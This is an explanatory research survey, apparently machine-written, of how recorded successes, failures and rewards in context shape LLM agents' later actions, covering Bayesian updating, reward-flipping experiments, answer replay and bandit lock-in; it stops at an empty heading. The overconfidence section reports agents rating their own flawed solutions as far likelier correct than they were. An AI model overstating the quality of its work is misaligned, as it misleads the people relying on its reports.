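# How recent successes and failures in context change what language-model agents do next

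## What an outcome history is and when it should change an agent's behaviour

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. An agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It reads its context (all the text available to it at that moment), takes an action such as running a command or editing a file, and receives an observation, which is added to the context before the next action. Companies use agents for long jobs, especially in programming, where one task can take hundreds of actions and some of them fail. Both successes and failures stay in the context, where they can make the agent better informed, but can also make it overconfident, stuck on a bad choice or erratic.

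### The loop and the record it leaves

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software around the model, called the harness, sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a tool call. The harness runs any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again, so each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. Each request is stateless, meaning it includes the whole history and doesn't rely on a record of the previous call. Once the prompt grows past a set size, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the history.

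The model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change while the agent acts. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write this as a ~ π_θ(· | h) in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. The agent draws its action a from a probability distribution that depends on the weights θ and the history h, and only h grows. In their work, h includes earlier attempts at the same task, and improvement across those attempts, driven by rewards in the context, is called in-context reinforcement learning. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) likewise defines learning as the dependence of a frozen model's actions on the growing transcript. A failure ten steps back can therefore affect the next action only through text, either the record of the failure itself or later observations of what it changed in the world.

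*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes the growth of the context as C(t+1) = C(t) ⊕ (a(t), o(t)), where ⊕ means that the harness appends the action a(t) and the observation o(t) to the existing context. A failed action therefore stays in the context word for word, followed by text reporting that it did not work.

A trajectory is the sequence of actions and observations in one attempt. The outcome history is the part of the context that shows how earlier actions turned out. Here is an invented trajectory for an agent whose task is to make a small program pass its date test.

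| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the file dates.py | The file's 40 lines appear |
| 2 | Run the tests with the option "--only dates" | Error: unknown option |
| 3 | Edit line 12 to read the month before the day, then run all tests | 1 test failed: expected 4 March, got 3 April |

Before step 4, the model has the task, its own three actions and the three observations. It has no running score and no outside information about whether the task is easy or the approach is sound. The error at step 2 rules out one spelling of a command and leaves the program unchanged, whereas step 3 changed the file, and the failed test shows fairly clearly that the day and month are reversed. A sensible step 4 uses that result to swap them.

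### How far a failure should move an estimate

To judge whether a reaction is excessive, we need an account of the proper reaction. The simplest account treats attempts as tosses of a biased coin, with the same unknown chance θ of success on every attempt. The agent's belief about θ is a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose height is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1). The mean of this distribution, a/(a+b), is the predicted chance of success on the next attempt.

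The probability of observing s successes and f failures is proportional to θ^s × (1−θ)^f. Multiplying this by the prior adds the exponents, so the new belief is Beta(a+s, b+f). *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) gives the full derivation.

| Prior | Estimate before | After three failures | After three successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(7, 3) | 70% | 7/13 = 54% | 10/13 = 77% |
| Beta(0.7, 0.3) | 70% | 0.7/4 = 17.5% | 3.7/4 = 92.5% |

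Both priors predict 70% success, but the first carries the weight of ten earlier attempts (7 + 3) and the second the weight of one. An agent that has used a tool many times might reasonably hold something like the first, and an agent new to the tool something like the second. Three failures therefore justify a small drop in the prediction under the first prior and a collapse under the second. Even under the first, three failures lower the prediction by 16 points while three successes raise it by 7, because an agent that expects 70% success learns more from a failure than from a success. So an agent that changes its behaviour after failures, or reacts more strongly to failures than to successes, is not necessarily biased.

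A model's current answer therefore does not show how it should respond to the next result. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Same Answer, Different Future*. An observer who starts with no preference and sees one head in two tosses puts the chance of heads next time at 50%, and so does an observer who sees twenty in forty. After three more tails, the first observer's prediction should fall to 29% and the second's only to 47%. They tested whether language models keep track of how much the earlier evidence should count. Nine open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), with 8 to 397 billion parameters, read either a written-out record of tosses or a summary of the counts, and then saw new tosses. The size of the shift in a model's prediction showed how many tosses the earlier evidence counted for. For 64 tosses, the correct figure is 64 in both formats.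 The models' figures ranged from 20 to 53 for the record and from 9 to 151 for the summary, and the largest models came no closer than the smallest. When a reasoning step first wrote the counts into the context, the figure was between 58 and 67.

The coin is a rough standard for agents because it assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that a result carries no information beyond success or failure. Real error messages often identify the cause of a failure, so one "permission denied" can justify giving up an approach at once, whatever the prior. The Beta calculation is a fair guide to how far bare successes and failures should move an estimate. Any larger shift needs a reason, either in the content of the observations or in a change in the world.

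### Overconfidence, rigidity and erratic behaviour

Overconfidence means predicting success more often than it occurs, and it is measured as the average predicted chance of success minus the actual success rate. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 programming tasks, then had a second agent running on the same model review each solution and estimate the chance that it was right. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73% on average against a true rate of 35%, Gemini 3 Pro 77% against 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 61% against 27%. The study dates from February 2026 and covers no later models. The gaps are large, but to show that the outcome history contributes to them, they would have to change when the recorded outcomes change.

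Rigidity means keeping to a choice after outcomes that should prompt a switch or a re-check. Suppose an agent holds the Beta(7, 3) belief about its present method and has a second method that works 60% of the time. After one failure, its estimate for the present method is 7/11, or 64%, so it should stay. After two, the estimate is 7/12, or 58%, so it should switch (leaving aside any drawbacks of switching itself and the value of learning more). With the weak prior, one failure already lowers the estimate to 35%. An agent that still repeats the method after five failures is rigid under either prior, but one that leaves after the first failure is hasty only under the strong prior. Experimenters can measure rigidity as the share of warranted switches that an agent fails to make.

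An agent behaves erratically if it changes its estimate or plan by more than the evidence supports, or if it behaves very differently in separate runs from the same start. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed seven models one coin toss per turn for a hundred turns and compared each prediction with the Bayesian answer from a Beta distribution. Smaller models often updated too little and stayed too near 0.5, while larger ones frequently updated too much and went too far towards 0 or 1. These were Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, which are old by the standards of late 2026.

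Agents vary a good deal between runs even when their outcome history has no effect, so a claim that failures make an agent erratic has to show more variation than this baseline. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trajectories from three open-weight models on a standard set of 500 programming tasks. Runs of the same agent on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and success rates varied between runs even when the sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was zero. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five.

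*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation in the outcome, the sequence of actions, and the resources used. For example, an agent might use 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) on one run and 50,000 on an identical request. The outcome measure divides the observed variance by the largest variance possible at a given success rate, because an agent that succeeds half the time will vary more than one that nearly always succeeds.

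### Win-stay, lose-shift

The win-stay, lose-shift rule is much simpler than Beta updating. An agent repeats a choice after a good outcome and changes it after a bad one. *Evolutionary games on graphs* traces the idea to the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1911 and adds an aspiration level, the payoff above which a result counts as a win. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (2024) credits Robbins with proposing the rule as an early method for bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown chances of paying out. The paper also likens the rule to the hot-hand fallacy, the belief that an option that has just won is on a streak.

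Whether an agent should follow win-stay, lose-shift (repeating an action after a success and switching after a failure) depends on how much one outcome reveals. A command that fails because it does not exist will fail again, so switching at once is correct. When outcomes are noisy and the chances of success are fixed, the rule makes an agent abandon good methods after chance failures. Suppose two methods succeed 70% and 40% of the time. An agent following the rule leaves the better method after 30% of its uses and the worse one after 60%, so in the long run it uses the better method for two thirds of its attempts and succeeds 60% of the time. It would succeed 55% of the time by choosing at random and 70% by always using the better method.

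Changing conditions favour quicker reactions. *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (2024) simulated the evolution of simple learners and found higher learning rates in volatile environments than in stable ones, where over-reacting to irregularities does harm. *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a compromise for a three-option bandit with drifting rewards, in which the agent abandons a preferred option only after three losses in a row. Neither switching after one failure nor waiting for a third is therefore irrational in itself.

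### Why finished transcripts mislead

The obvious way to study outcome histories is to compare completed trajectories that contain many failures with those that contain few. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The model completed 40.1% of tasks when the record contained no failed actions or error messages, and 6.7% when these took up at least 40% of the record. GPT-5.1 showed a similar pattern on ALFWorld, succeeding in 80.5% of error-free runs and 33.3% of runs with errors.

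Hard tasks produce both more failures and less success, so that comparison is weaker evidence than it seems that recorded failures do damage. Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks, with 90% success and errors in 10% of runs, and 100 hard ones, with 20% success and errors in 80% of runs. Even if errors have no effect on what follows, the error-free runs will show 77% success (85 of 110) and the runs with errors 28% (25 of 90). The gap of almost fifty points comes entirely from the mix of tasks. Wang and colleagues raise the same problem with their own comparison, and they add that repeated failed attempts can affect both the record and the result. Their agent had only 20 turns per task, so every failed action also left it fewer turns to finish.

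Reading the transcripts more carefully does not solve the problem. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) object to the common practice of having a person or a model read a finished trajectory and name the cause of failure, because this cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely occurred alongside it. They had two language-model coders review 41 papers on agent failure. One coder found only one paper that restored a working state mid-task and let the same agent continue from there, and the other found three.

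### Matched interventions

A matched intervention keeps task difficulty equal by changing only the outcome history. The experimenter stops an agent mid-task, makes copies of the situation, edits the history in one copy, and lets each continue with the same task, environment state and remaining budget. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list four kinds of edit: repairing the errors in the record, attributing the same words to a different source, substituting inert or idealised text of equal length, and inserting an error (or a stale value or a summary) where none occurred.

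Wang and colleagues inserted one to three failed actions, with their error messages, a quarter or half of the way through a trajectory. They chose actions that did not change the household. One such turn lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. Neutral turns of the same length also lowered it, so part of the drop came from the longer context. The content of the failures accounted for a further 1.9 to 3.8 points. An ideal decision-maker would lose nothing by reading about a few useless commands, so this is a real effect, but it is far smaller than the 33-point gap in the raw transcripts. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one to three inserted turns add fewer failures than there are in a record that is 40% errors. The result also covers only one small model in one simulation. Deleting a failed turn raised success by 2.0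 to 2.5 points, but deletion also shortens the context, so this figure mixes both effects.

If an experimenter edits a failed run and it then succeeds, the edit may not be the cause, since a second try sometimes works anyway. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, using conversations that revealed a task piece by piece. They replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and generated the final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a smaller set, a replacement padded to the original length gave nearly the same gain as the short one (0.068 against 0.069), so the gain did not come from brevity. They also edited one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. Most single edits changed nothing, but 63.7%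 of the conversations contained at least one reply whose removal improved the score. For one model, Qwen3-14B, they also replayed conversations without any edit, and the edited versions did better on average than these replays.

The choice of tasks also matters, because an edit's effect is hard to detect when the agent always or never succeeds. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes a design that uses tasks with success rates between 20% and 80%. The design starts the agent with the first steps of an earlier successful or failed run on the same task, and reruns every tool call so that the observations match the environment's current state.

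That last precaution guards against a mismatch between the record and the world. In the invented trajectory above, an experimenter can safely delete step 2, because the mistyped option changed nothing. Deleting step 3 would leave the agent with an altered file and no record of having altered it, which is unlikely to happen in normal work. Restoring the state can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved, then restored, 24 mid-task states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the position of the random-number generator. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position too, all 24 matched the original run.

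## Whether agents learn from rewards or copy what they see

Agents often do better on later attempts at a task when they can read their earlier ones. They may be learning from the rewards which attempts went well, or they may only be benefiting from having more attempts to draw on. Experimenters can test this by editing the numerical rewards. These are the easiest part of the history to edit, because changing them leaves every action and observation as it was.

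### Improving from past attempts and rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. In-context reinforcement learning aims for the same improvement without changing the weights. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) use a minimal four-step version in *Reward Is Enough*.

1. The model reads the task and makes an attempt.
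2. A scoring program, or a separate call to the same model, gives the attempt a number.
3. The harness stores the attempt together with the number, which it tags with the word "Reward".
4. The harness builds a new prompt from all the stored attempts and rewards, the task and a short instruction, and the model tries again.

The model gets no written feedback. Its instructions either alternate between trying something completely different and aiming for a higher reward, or let it choose between the two.

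One of the tasks is the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In one attempt with 4, 9, 10 and 13, the first step is 10 − 4 = 6, which earns 3 points because (13 − 9) × 6 can still make 24. The next step, 13 − 6 = 7, earns 0 because 7 and 9 cannot make 24. On the next attempt, the model can see from the rewards in its context which step to change.

Song and colleagues compared this method with three others. Best-of-N makes many separate attempts and keeps the best. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its own answer in writing and revises it. In Reflexion, the model writes a reflection after each attempt and reads its reflections before the next. GPT-4.1 attempted 100 Game of 24 puzzles and also supplied the rewards. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini worked on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments that scores each attempt out of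 100. The table shows the best result reached during a run, averaged over tasks.

| Method | Game of 24 | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Past attempts with rewards, alternating instructions | 90% | 88 |
| Past attempts with rewards, model chooses | 84% | 87 |
| Self-Refine | 47% | 83 |
| Best-of-N | 49% | 75 |
| Reflexion | 44% | 74 |

The advantage was smaller on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, where Qwen3-32B solved 23% unaided, 47% with past attempts and rewards, and 43% with Self-Refine. With its reasoning mode on, the model solved more with Self-Refine (83%) than with past attempts and rewards (80%).

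The methods in these comparisons also differ in the text they put in the context, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of the reward. Song and colleagues therefore changed one part of their own method at a time. Performance fell when they set every reward to zero or kept only the last three attempts in the context. They published these results as curves, without numbers for the size of the drop. The model also did much worse with no rewards and only an instruction to try something different, so variety among the attempts does not explain the gains.

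However, giving every attempt a reward of zero differs from giving no reward, because it labels even nearly correct attempts as worthless, and that false label might do harm by itself. The attempts in the context also stop being comparable across runs after the first round, because each run accumulates its own.

In one experiment, GPT-4.1 mini had to write the abstracts of 30 papers published after its training, given only their titles. The reward measured how much of the real abstract's wording each attempt contained. After 200 rounds the score reached 0.59, while the best of 1,024 separate attempts reached 0.44. The model could not have remembered these abstracts, so the rewards probably guided it. But the experiment had no comparison run with rewards set to zero, and the score would also rise if the abstracts got longer.

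In the other experiment, Song and colleagues attached random rewards of 1 or 10 to the same responses and examined 2,048 attention heads in Qwen3-32B, the components that control which earlier text the model uses. Attention to a response varied with its reward in 597 of these heads, compared with about 102 expected by chance. The rewards therefore affect the model's attention, but they might still have little effect on its output.

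### Changing the rewards and keeping the attempts

Kwon, Koh and colleagues tested the role of the reward more directly in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (2026). They used ScienceWorld and two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the reward is the share of automatic tests that a program passes. Qwen-3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, worked on 40 tasks from each set. It made 50 attempts at each programming problem and 10 at each ScienceWorld task, with up to ten past attempts in the context.

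The model saw past attempts with their true rewards, with flipped rewards (so that the best attempt had the worst score), with random rewards, or with no rewards. In a fifth condition, it saw no past attempts. On all three sets, it did clearly better with true rewards than with no past attempts. Flipped rewards left most of this gain in place, with scores slightly below those for true rewards on the programming sets. If the model had been learning from the rewards, flipping them should have erased the gain or turned it into a loss. Random and missing rewards gave almost the same curves as true ones.

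With 40 tasks per set, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from true rewards. On HumanEval+, final scores were 3.7 percentage points higher with true rewards than with none (95% confidence interval −5.6 to 13.0). The intervals for the other two sets also included zero, as did those comparing true with random rewards.

Each run in this experiment still built its own record, so a second experiment held the record fixed. For each task, Kwon and colleagues sampled five attempts and showed a model the same five under every set of rewards. Six models each worked on 30 problems from each of the two programming sets, for a total of 360 task-model pairs.

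| Result | Definition | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | True rewards did no better than an empty record | 213 (59%) |
| Improvement regardless of reward | True rewards beat an empty record, but random or flipped rewards did at least as well | 133 (37%) |
| Reward-sensitive improvement | True rewards beat an empty record, random rewards and flipped rewards | 14 (4%) |

The models were Qwen-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3.5-9B, GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. GPT-5-mini improved on 39 of its 60 problems and Llama-3.1-8B on 10, but each had only two reward-sensitive improvements. Within this range, a more capable model benefited more from the record without depending more on the rewards.

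The experiment cannot establish that rewards matter as little as the figure of 14 suggests. If rewards had no effect and only chance separated the scores for true, random and flipped rewards, true rewards would come first in at least a third of the 147 improving pairs, or 49. It is hard to explain why the actual count is so much lower unless many pairs ended in ties, which the definitions count as improvement regardless of reward. Ties are likely on short programming problems where scores are already near the maximum. If five examples are enough for a model to pass every test, accurate rewards cannot raise its score, whether or not the model uses them.

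Results were less extreme in the first experiment, where the record grew with each attempt. By the same definitions, half of the improvements on MBPP+ were reward-sensitive. The form of the reward also mattered. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numerical rewards in ScienceWorld with four grades from "failure" to "success", flipped grades led to worse results than true ones. They did not test any model with more than 100 billion parameters or any of the leading models of late 2026.

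### How often a model repeats an answer it has seen

If rewards contribute so little, the attempts themselves must account for most of the improvement. To see how the model uses them, Kwon and colleagues measured replay, which is repeating an answer already in the context. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B ten of its own earlier answers to a programming problem and sampled 500 new ones. A new answer counted as a replay if its code had the same structure as an earlier answer's, ignoring superficial differences. The table gives the share of new answers that matched the lowest-reward answer, the highest-reward answer, or any of the ten.

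| Context | Lowest-reward answer | Highest-reward answer | Any of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% | 16.3% |
| Ten answers, no rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% | 34.3% |
| Ten answers, true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% | 30.5% |
| Ten answers, all rewards zero | 2.3% | 1.7% | about 27% |
| Ten answers, true rewards, instruction not to repeat failures | 2.4% | 2.3% | about 30% |

The first row is above zero because a model often writes the same program twice without seeing the first version. Showing the answers without rewards doubled overall replay, and replay of the worst answer rose more than replay of the best. Neither marking every answer as a complete failure nor telling the model to try a meaningfully different approach reduced replay much.

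An answer's position in the context had a larger effect than either. When the highest-reward answer came last, the rate at which the model repeated it rose from 3.0% to 13.2%. For the lowest-reward answer, the same position raised the rate only from 2.5% to 3.2%, so the model did not simply repeat whatever it had read most recently.

Replay counts miss changes in answers that remain rare, so Kwon and colleagues also used a leave-one-out measure. They calculated the logarithm of the probability that the model would write a given answer with all ten answers in the context. They then removed that answer from the context, repeated the calculation and took the difference, averaged over the tokens of the answer:

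ΔLOO = log P(answer | all ten) − log P(answer | the other nine)

Without rewards, the difference for the lowest-reward answer was 0.416, so seeing that answer made each of its tokens about 1.5 times as likely on average (e^0.416 ≈ 1.5). For the highest-reward answer, the difference was 0.162, or about 1.2 times as likely. Part of this gap may come from the measure. Good answers to a short problem tend to resemble one another, so removing one often leaves a similar one in the context, and the model may have been likely to write the removed answer anyway.

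Rewards shifted these figures in the direction reinforcement learning would predict. The true low reward reduced the figure for the worst answer from 0.416 to 0.360, and a false high reward raised it from 0.416 to 0.474. Kwon and colleagues put the effect of reward at about 14% of the effect of seeing the answer, because the larger change, 0.058, is 14% of 0.416.

That percentage depends on which conditions are compared. Between the true low reward and the false high one, the figure changes by 0.114, or 27% of 0.416. Rewards mattered even more to how often agents actually replayed the best answer. Seeing it without a reward raised its replay rate by 0.7 percentage points, and adding its true reward raised the rate by a further 1.2. Differences this small are also uncertain, since Kwon and colleagues give the replay rate of the best answer under a falsely low reward as 1.6% in one place and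 2.4% in another. The evidence supports a weak effect of reward on how often agents replay bad answers, but not a precise ratio for all answers.

Reasoning may strengthen the effect. In most of these tests, Qwen-3.5-9B had to return only code. When it could write a short thought first, it replayed the best answer in 5.7% of samples and the worst in 1.3%, compared with 3.0% and 2.5% without the thought. The leave-one-out figures showed no such separation, and this is one condition with one model, but the result suggests that a model needs to reason before it can make much use of a reward.

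Replay also explains only part of how the model uses its past attempts. On MBPP+, Qwen-3.5-9B scored an average of 0.245 with its own attempts in the context. It averaged 0.243 when Kwon and colleagues shuffled the middle lines of those attempts, and 0.242 when they inserted a random token that stopped the code from running. A faithful copy of broken code would fail every test, so the model must have corrected the faults or taken something looser from the attempts, perhaps the overall shape of a solution. With attempts at a different problem in the context instead, the average fell to 0.122. The comparison was less clear on ScienceWorld, where the model's own attempts helped about as little as attempts at a different task.

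### Do the two papers conflict?

Both groups find that performance improves as a model sees more of its own attempts, and signs that the model registers the rewards. They disagree about whether the improvement depends on those rewards. An earlier study suggests that the answer varies with how much information a reward provides.

Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, asked models to sort customers' messages to a bank into 77 categories without showing them the list of categories. This task is a form of bandit problem in which each choice comes with a new question. The model guessed a category, received feedback in words on whether the guess was right, and then moved on to the next message. Llama 3.1 8B began at 17.2% accuracy. In the set-up that worked best, each prompt included a random tenth of the stored guesses, and accuracy after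 10,000 messages depended heavily on the feedback.

| Guesses the model could see | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct guesses only | 66.0% |
| All guesses, true feedback | 45.8% |
| All guesses, no feedback | 30.8% |
| All guesses, inverted feedback | 28.2% |
| Wrong guesses only | 21.4% |

With all guesses in the record, the model scored 15 points higher with true feedback than with none, so here it did use the outcomes. Removing the wrong guesses added another 20 points, even though the feedback clearly marked them as wrong. A filter in the harness removes them, so the model doesn't need to be able to interpret rewards to benefit.

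The results most likely differ from Kwon and colleagues' because of the information in the feedback. A model cannot work out from a customer's message which categories the bank uses, so it can learn them only from the feedback. A programming problem states what the program must do, so the model can judge much of its earlier code without feedback. The Game of 24 may fall in between, because a reward for each step shows exactly where an attempt went wrong.

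Both papers use ScienceWorld, but they test different models and present rewards differently. Song and colleagues put a reward after each action in the record, whereas Kwon and colleagues include each past episode in the prompt with its total score.

The conflict is therefore mostly about interpretation. Song and colleagues show that a record of attempts and rewards can produce large gains, but their evidence that the rewards are responsible rests on a control that mislabels every attempt. Kwon and colleagues use better controls, but on tasks where a reward often adds little. Their results show that a model can improve from a rewarded record without learning from the rewards, but not that rewards are useless everywhere. The most informative next test would be to give GPT-4.1 flipped and random rewards in the Game of 24, which neither group did.

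### Training models to use earlier outcomes

Models may make weak use of rewards partly because of how companies train them. Standard reinforcement learning for agents scores each attempt separately, so a failed attempt gets no reward even if it reveals how to succeed next time. In cross-episode meta-reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times in a row with its earlier attempts in context, and training gives early actions credit for later success.

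In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the credit for an action is the reward still to come in the current attempt, plus γ times the total reward of the next attempt, plus γ² times the total reward of the one after. With γ = 0.6 and a reward of 1 for success, each action in a failed first attempt gets a credit of 0.6 if the second attempt succeeds and 0.36 if only the third does. With γ = 0, the credit is the same as in ordinary training.

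Qwen3-4B was trained both ways, with the same number of attempts per update, on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Minesweeper and a simulated online shop. The table shows the share of tasks solved within one attempt and within three.

| Task | Best ordinary training | Cross-episode training |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% → 44.1% | 42.4% → 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% → 55.1% | 44.1% → 74.4% |
| Online shop | 73.4% → 75.2% | 67.8% → 89.1% |

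In Minesweeper and the shop, cross-episode training lowered the share of tasks solved on the first attempt and raised the share solved at least once in three attempts. The model may have learned to use early attempts to gather information. But more varied attempts would also raise success within three attempts, and Jiang and colleagues did find more variety after cross-episode training.

Lin and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because they measured success only on the third attempt and used games that were absent from training. They trained Qwen3-8B on five games, including Wordle and Blackjack, and tested it on mazes and on Mastermind, where the player deduces a hidden sequence. In the mazes, the original model succeeded on 22% of third attempts, the model with ordinary training on 45%, and the model with cross-episode training on 55%. The corresponding figures for Mastermind were 27%,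 21% and 59%. A 14-billion-parameter version matched GPT-5.2 on average across the two games. The 32,000-token context limited every test to three attempts, so the tests were very short compared with the work of a programming agent.

Cross-episode training also made the model explore more after a failure, though by less than one might expect from the success rates. After failing on its first attempt, the original model reached an average of 1.6 new states on its second, compared with 4.1 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 4.7 after cross-episode training. Most of the extra exploration therefore came from reinforcement learning of either kind, and the larger benefit of cross-episode training probably came from how the model used what it found.

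*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea by training only on the final attempt's reward and by applying it to settings with several agents.

These results are good evidence that training can improve how models use past attempts. They are weaker evidence about numerical rewards, because models could learn instead from the walls they find in a maze or the detailed feedback Mastermind gives on each guess. Flipping the rewards in the context of a model trained across episodes would show whether the model had also learned to rely on them.

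The form of the record mattered even after this training. In Sokoban, Jiang and colleagues' model solved 34.8% of tasks within three attempts when trained with only its raw past attempts in context, and 56.4% when trained with only written reflections on those attempts. Kwon and colleagues' replay experiment offers a possible reason. When they replaced the ten answers with a written summary of what had gone wrong, about 12% of new answers matched any of the ten, fewer than when the model saw the problem alone.

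### Recorded failures as examples

Seeing a failed action can make a model more likely to repeat it, because the model can imitate the action's words even when the recorded failure should discourage it. Qwen-3.5-9B wrote its worst answer in 0.7% of samples when it had not seen that answer, and in 2.5% when it had seen it with its true low score. *Feedback That Backfires* reports the same effect with tool calls, where small models produced the failed call word for word on 19% of items after seeing it fail and on none before.

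Most attempts after a failure are still new, and a detailed error message can do far more than a bare score to steer the agent away from a mistake. The risk of replay is greatest when an agent keeps retrying the same small job, such as a single edit to a file, because its context fills with near-identical attempts. In Kwon and colleagues' experiment, earlier attempts raised replay only when they were at the same problem. A low score beside each attempt does little to prevent replay in that situation.

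## Sticking with an early choice

An agent can change its wording at every step and still rely on the same tool, source or approach, for example when it keeps rephrasing a search that leads nowhere. We can't judge whether it should have switched without knowing how good the alternatives were, and in most real tasks we don't know. Researchers therefore often use bandit tasks, in which they set the quality of every option themselves.

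### The bandit task

The options in a bandit task are called arms, after the levers of slot machines. In the simplest version, each arm gives a reward of 1 with a fixed, hidden probability and otherwise gives 0. In each round, the agent chooses one arm and sees only that arm's reward. Its goal is to maximize its total reward. Exploitation means choosing the arm that looks best so far, and exploration means choosing another arm to learn about it.

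Bandit tasks isolate rigidity because they leave few other causes of failure. Choosing an arm takes no skill, earlier choices don't change the arms, and everything relevant is in a short list of past choices and payoffs. If an agent keeps choosing a poor arm, the reason must be how it uses that list.

A simple greedy player shows how an early choice can become permanent. Suppose one arm succeeds 60% of the time and four others succeed 40% of the time. The player tries each arm once, then always picks the arm with the highest average. If the best arm fails on its single trial and any other arm succeeds, the best arm's average stays at 0, while the other arm's average can never fall back to 0. The player therefore never returns to the best arm. This happens with probability 0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴), or about 35%. Playing longer doesn't help, because the player has stopped collecting evidence about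 the best arm.

### Early evidence of lock-in

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave this five-armed task to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They counted suffix failures, which are runs where the model never chooses the best arm again after a given round. When GPT-4 played 20 runs of 500 rounds with a basic prompt, more than 60% were suffix failures. The other runs mostly settled on the best arm early. In games of 100 rounds, such successful runs kept the average reward high enough to hide much of the problem, but over 500 rounds GPT-4 earned far less than good bandit algorithms do.

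In 48% of 100-round games, the greedy player never chose the best arm in the second half. Two standard algorithms failed this way much less often. Upper confidence bound (UCB), which adds a bonus to the average of any arm it has rarely tried, failed in 2% of games. Thompson sampling failed in 1%. It draws a plausible value for each arm from a probability distribution based on the results so far, then picks the arm with the highest value.

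Krishnamurthy and colleagues compared ten GPT-4 set-ups on this task. Two of them asked the model for a probability for each arm, which removed the suffix failures, but GPT-4 then spread its choices almost evenly instead of favouring the better arm. One set-up avoided both problems with a prompt that hinted at the need to explore, asked the model to reason, and replaced the list of rounds with a count and an average for each arm. In 40 further runs of 200 rounds, suffix failures occurred in 3% of runs with this summary and 12% with the raw list, so the format of the record mattered even when its content was the same.

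*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) suggests a reason for lock-in. Claude 1.3 played pairs of slot machines in four imaginary casinos, and the researchers modelled its choices with the Rescorla-Wagner rule from psychology. After a payoff r, the rule changes a machine's estimated value from V to V + α(r − V). The learning rate α is the share of the surprise, r − V, that is added to the estimate. The best fit had a learning rate of 0.87 for payoffs better than expected and 0.10 for worse ones. At these rates, if a machine's value starts halfway between the worst and best payoffs, one win raises it to 94% of the maximum, and it then takes six losses in a row to bring it back below halfway.

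When the prompt also reported what the unchosen machine would have paid, the imbalance reversed for that machine. The imbalance disappeared when another player made the choice. People show a similar but weaker pattern. However, the fitted rules had no separate term for a habit of repeating the last choice. Such a habit can look like slow learning from losses, because both keep the player at the same machine after a bad result.

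Later results are more mixed. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) found that models exploited well in small bandit tasks and less well in moderately sized ones, and that reasoning models did better than other models of the same size and provider. *DORA Explorer* (2026) uses suffix failures to test a method for making models explore more without training. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose 50 times between two other agents that could do a job for them. They typically committed to one within the first few rounds, and in many of the 30 runs they committed to the worse one. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that people keep pursuing a goal long after a better one becomes available. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so to about the same degree, while other models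 differed widely.

### Two planets

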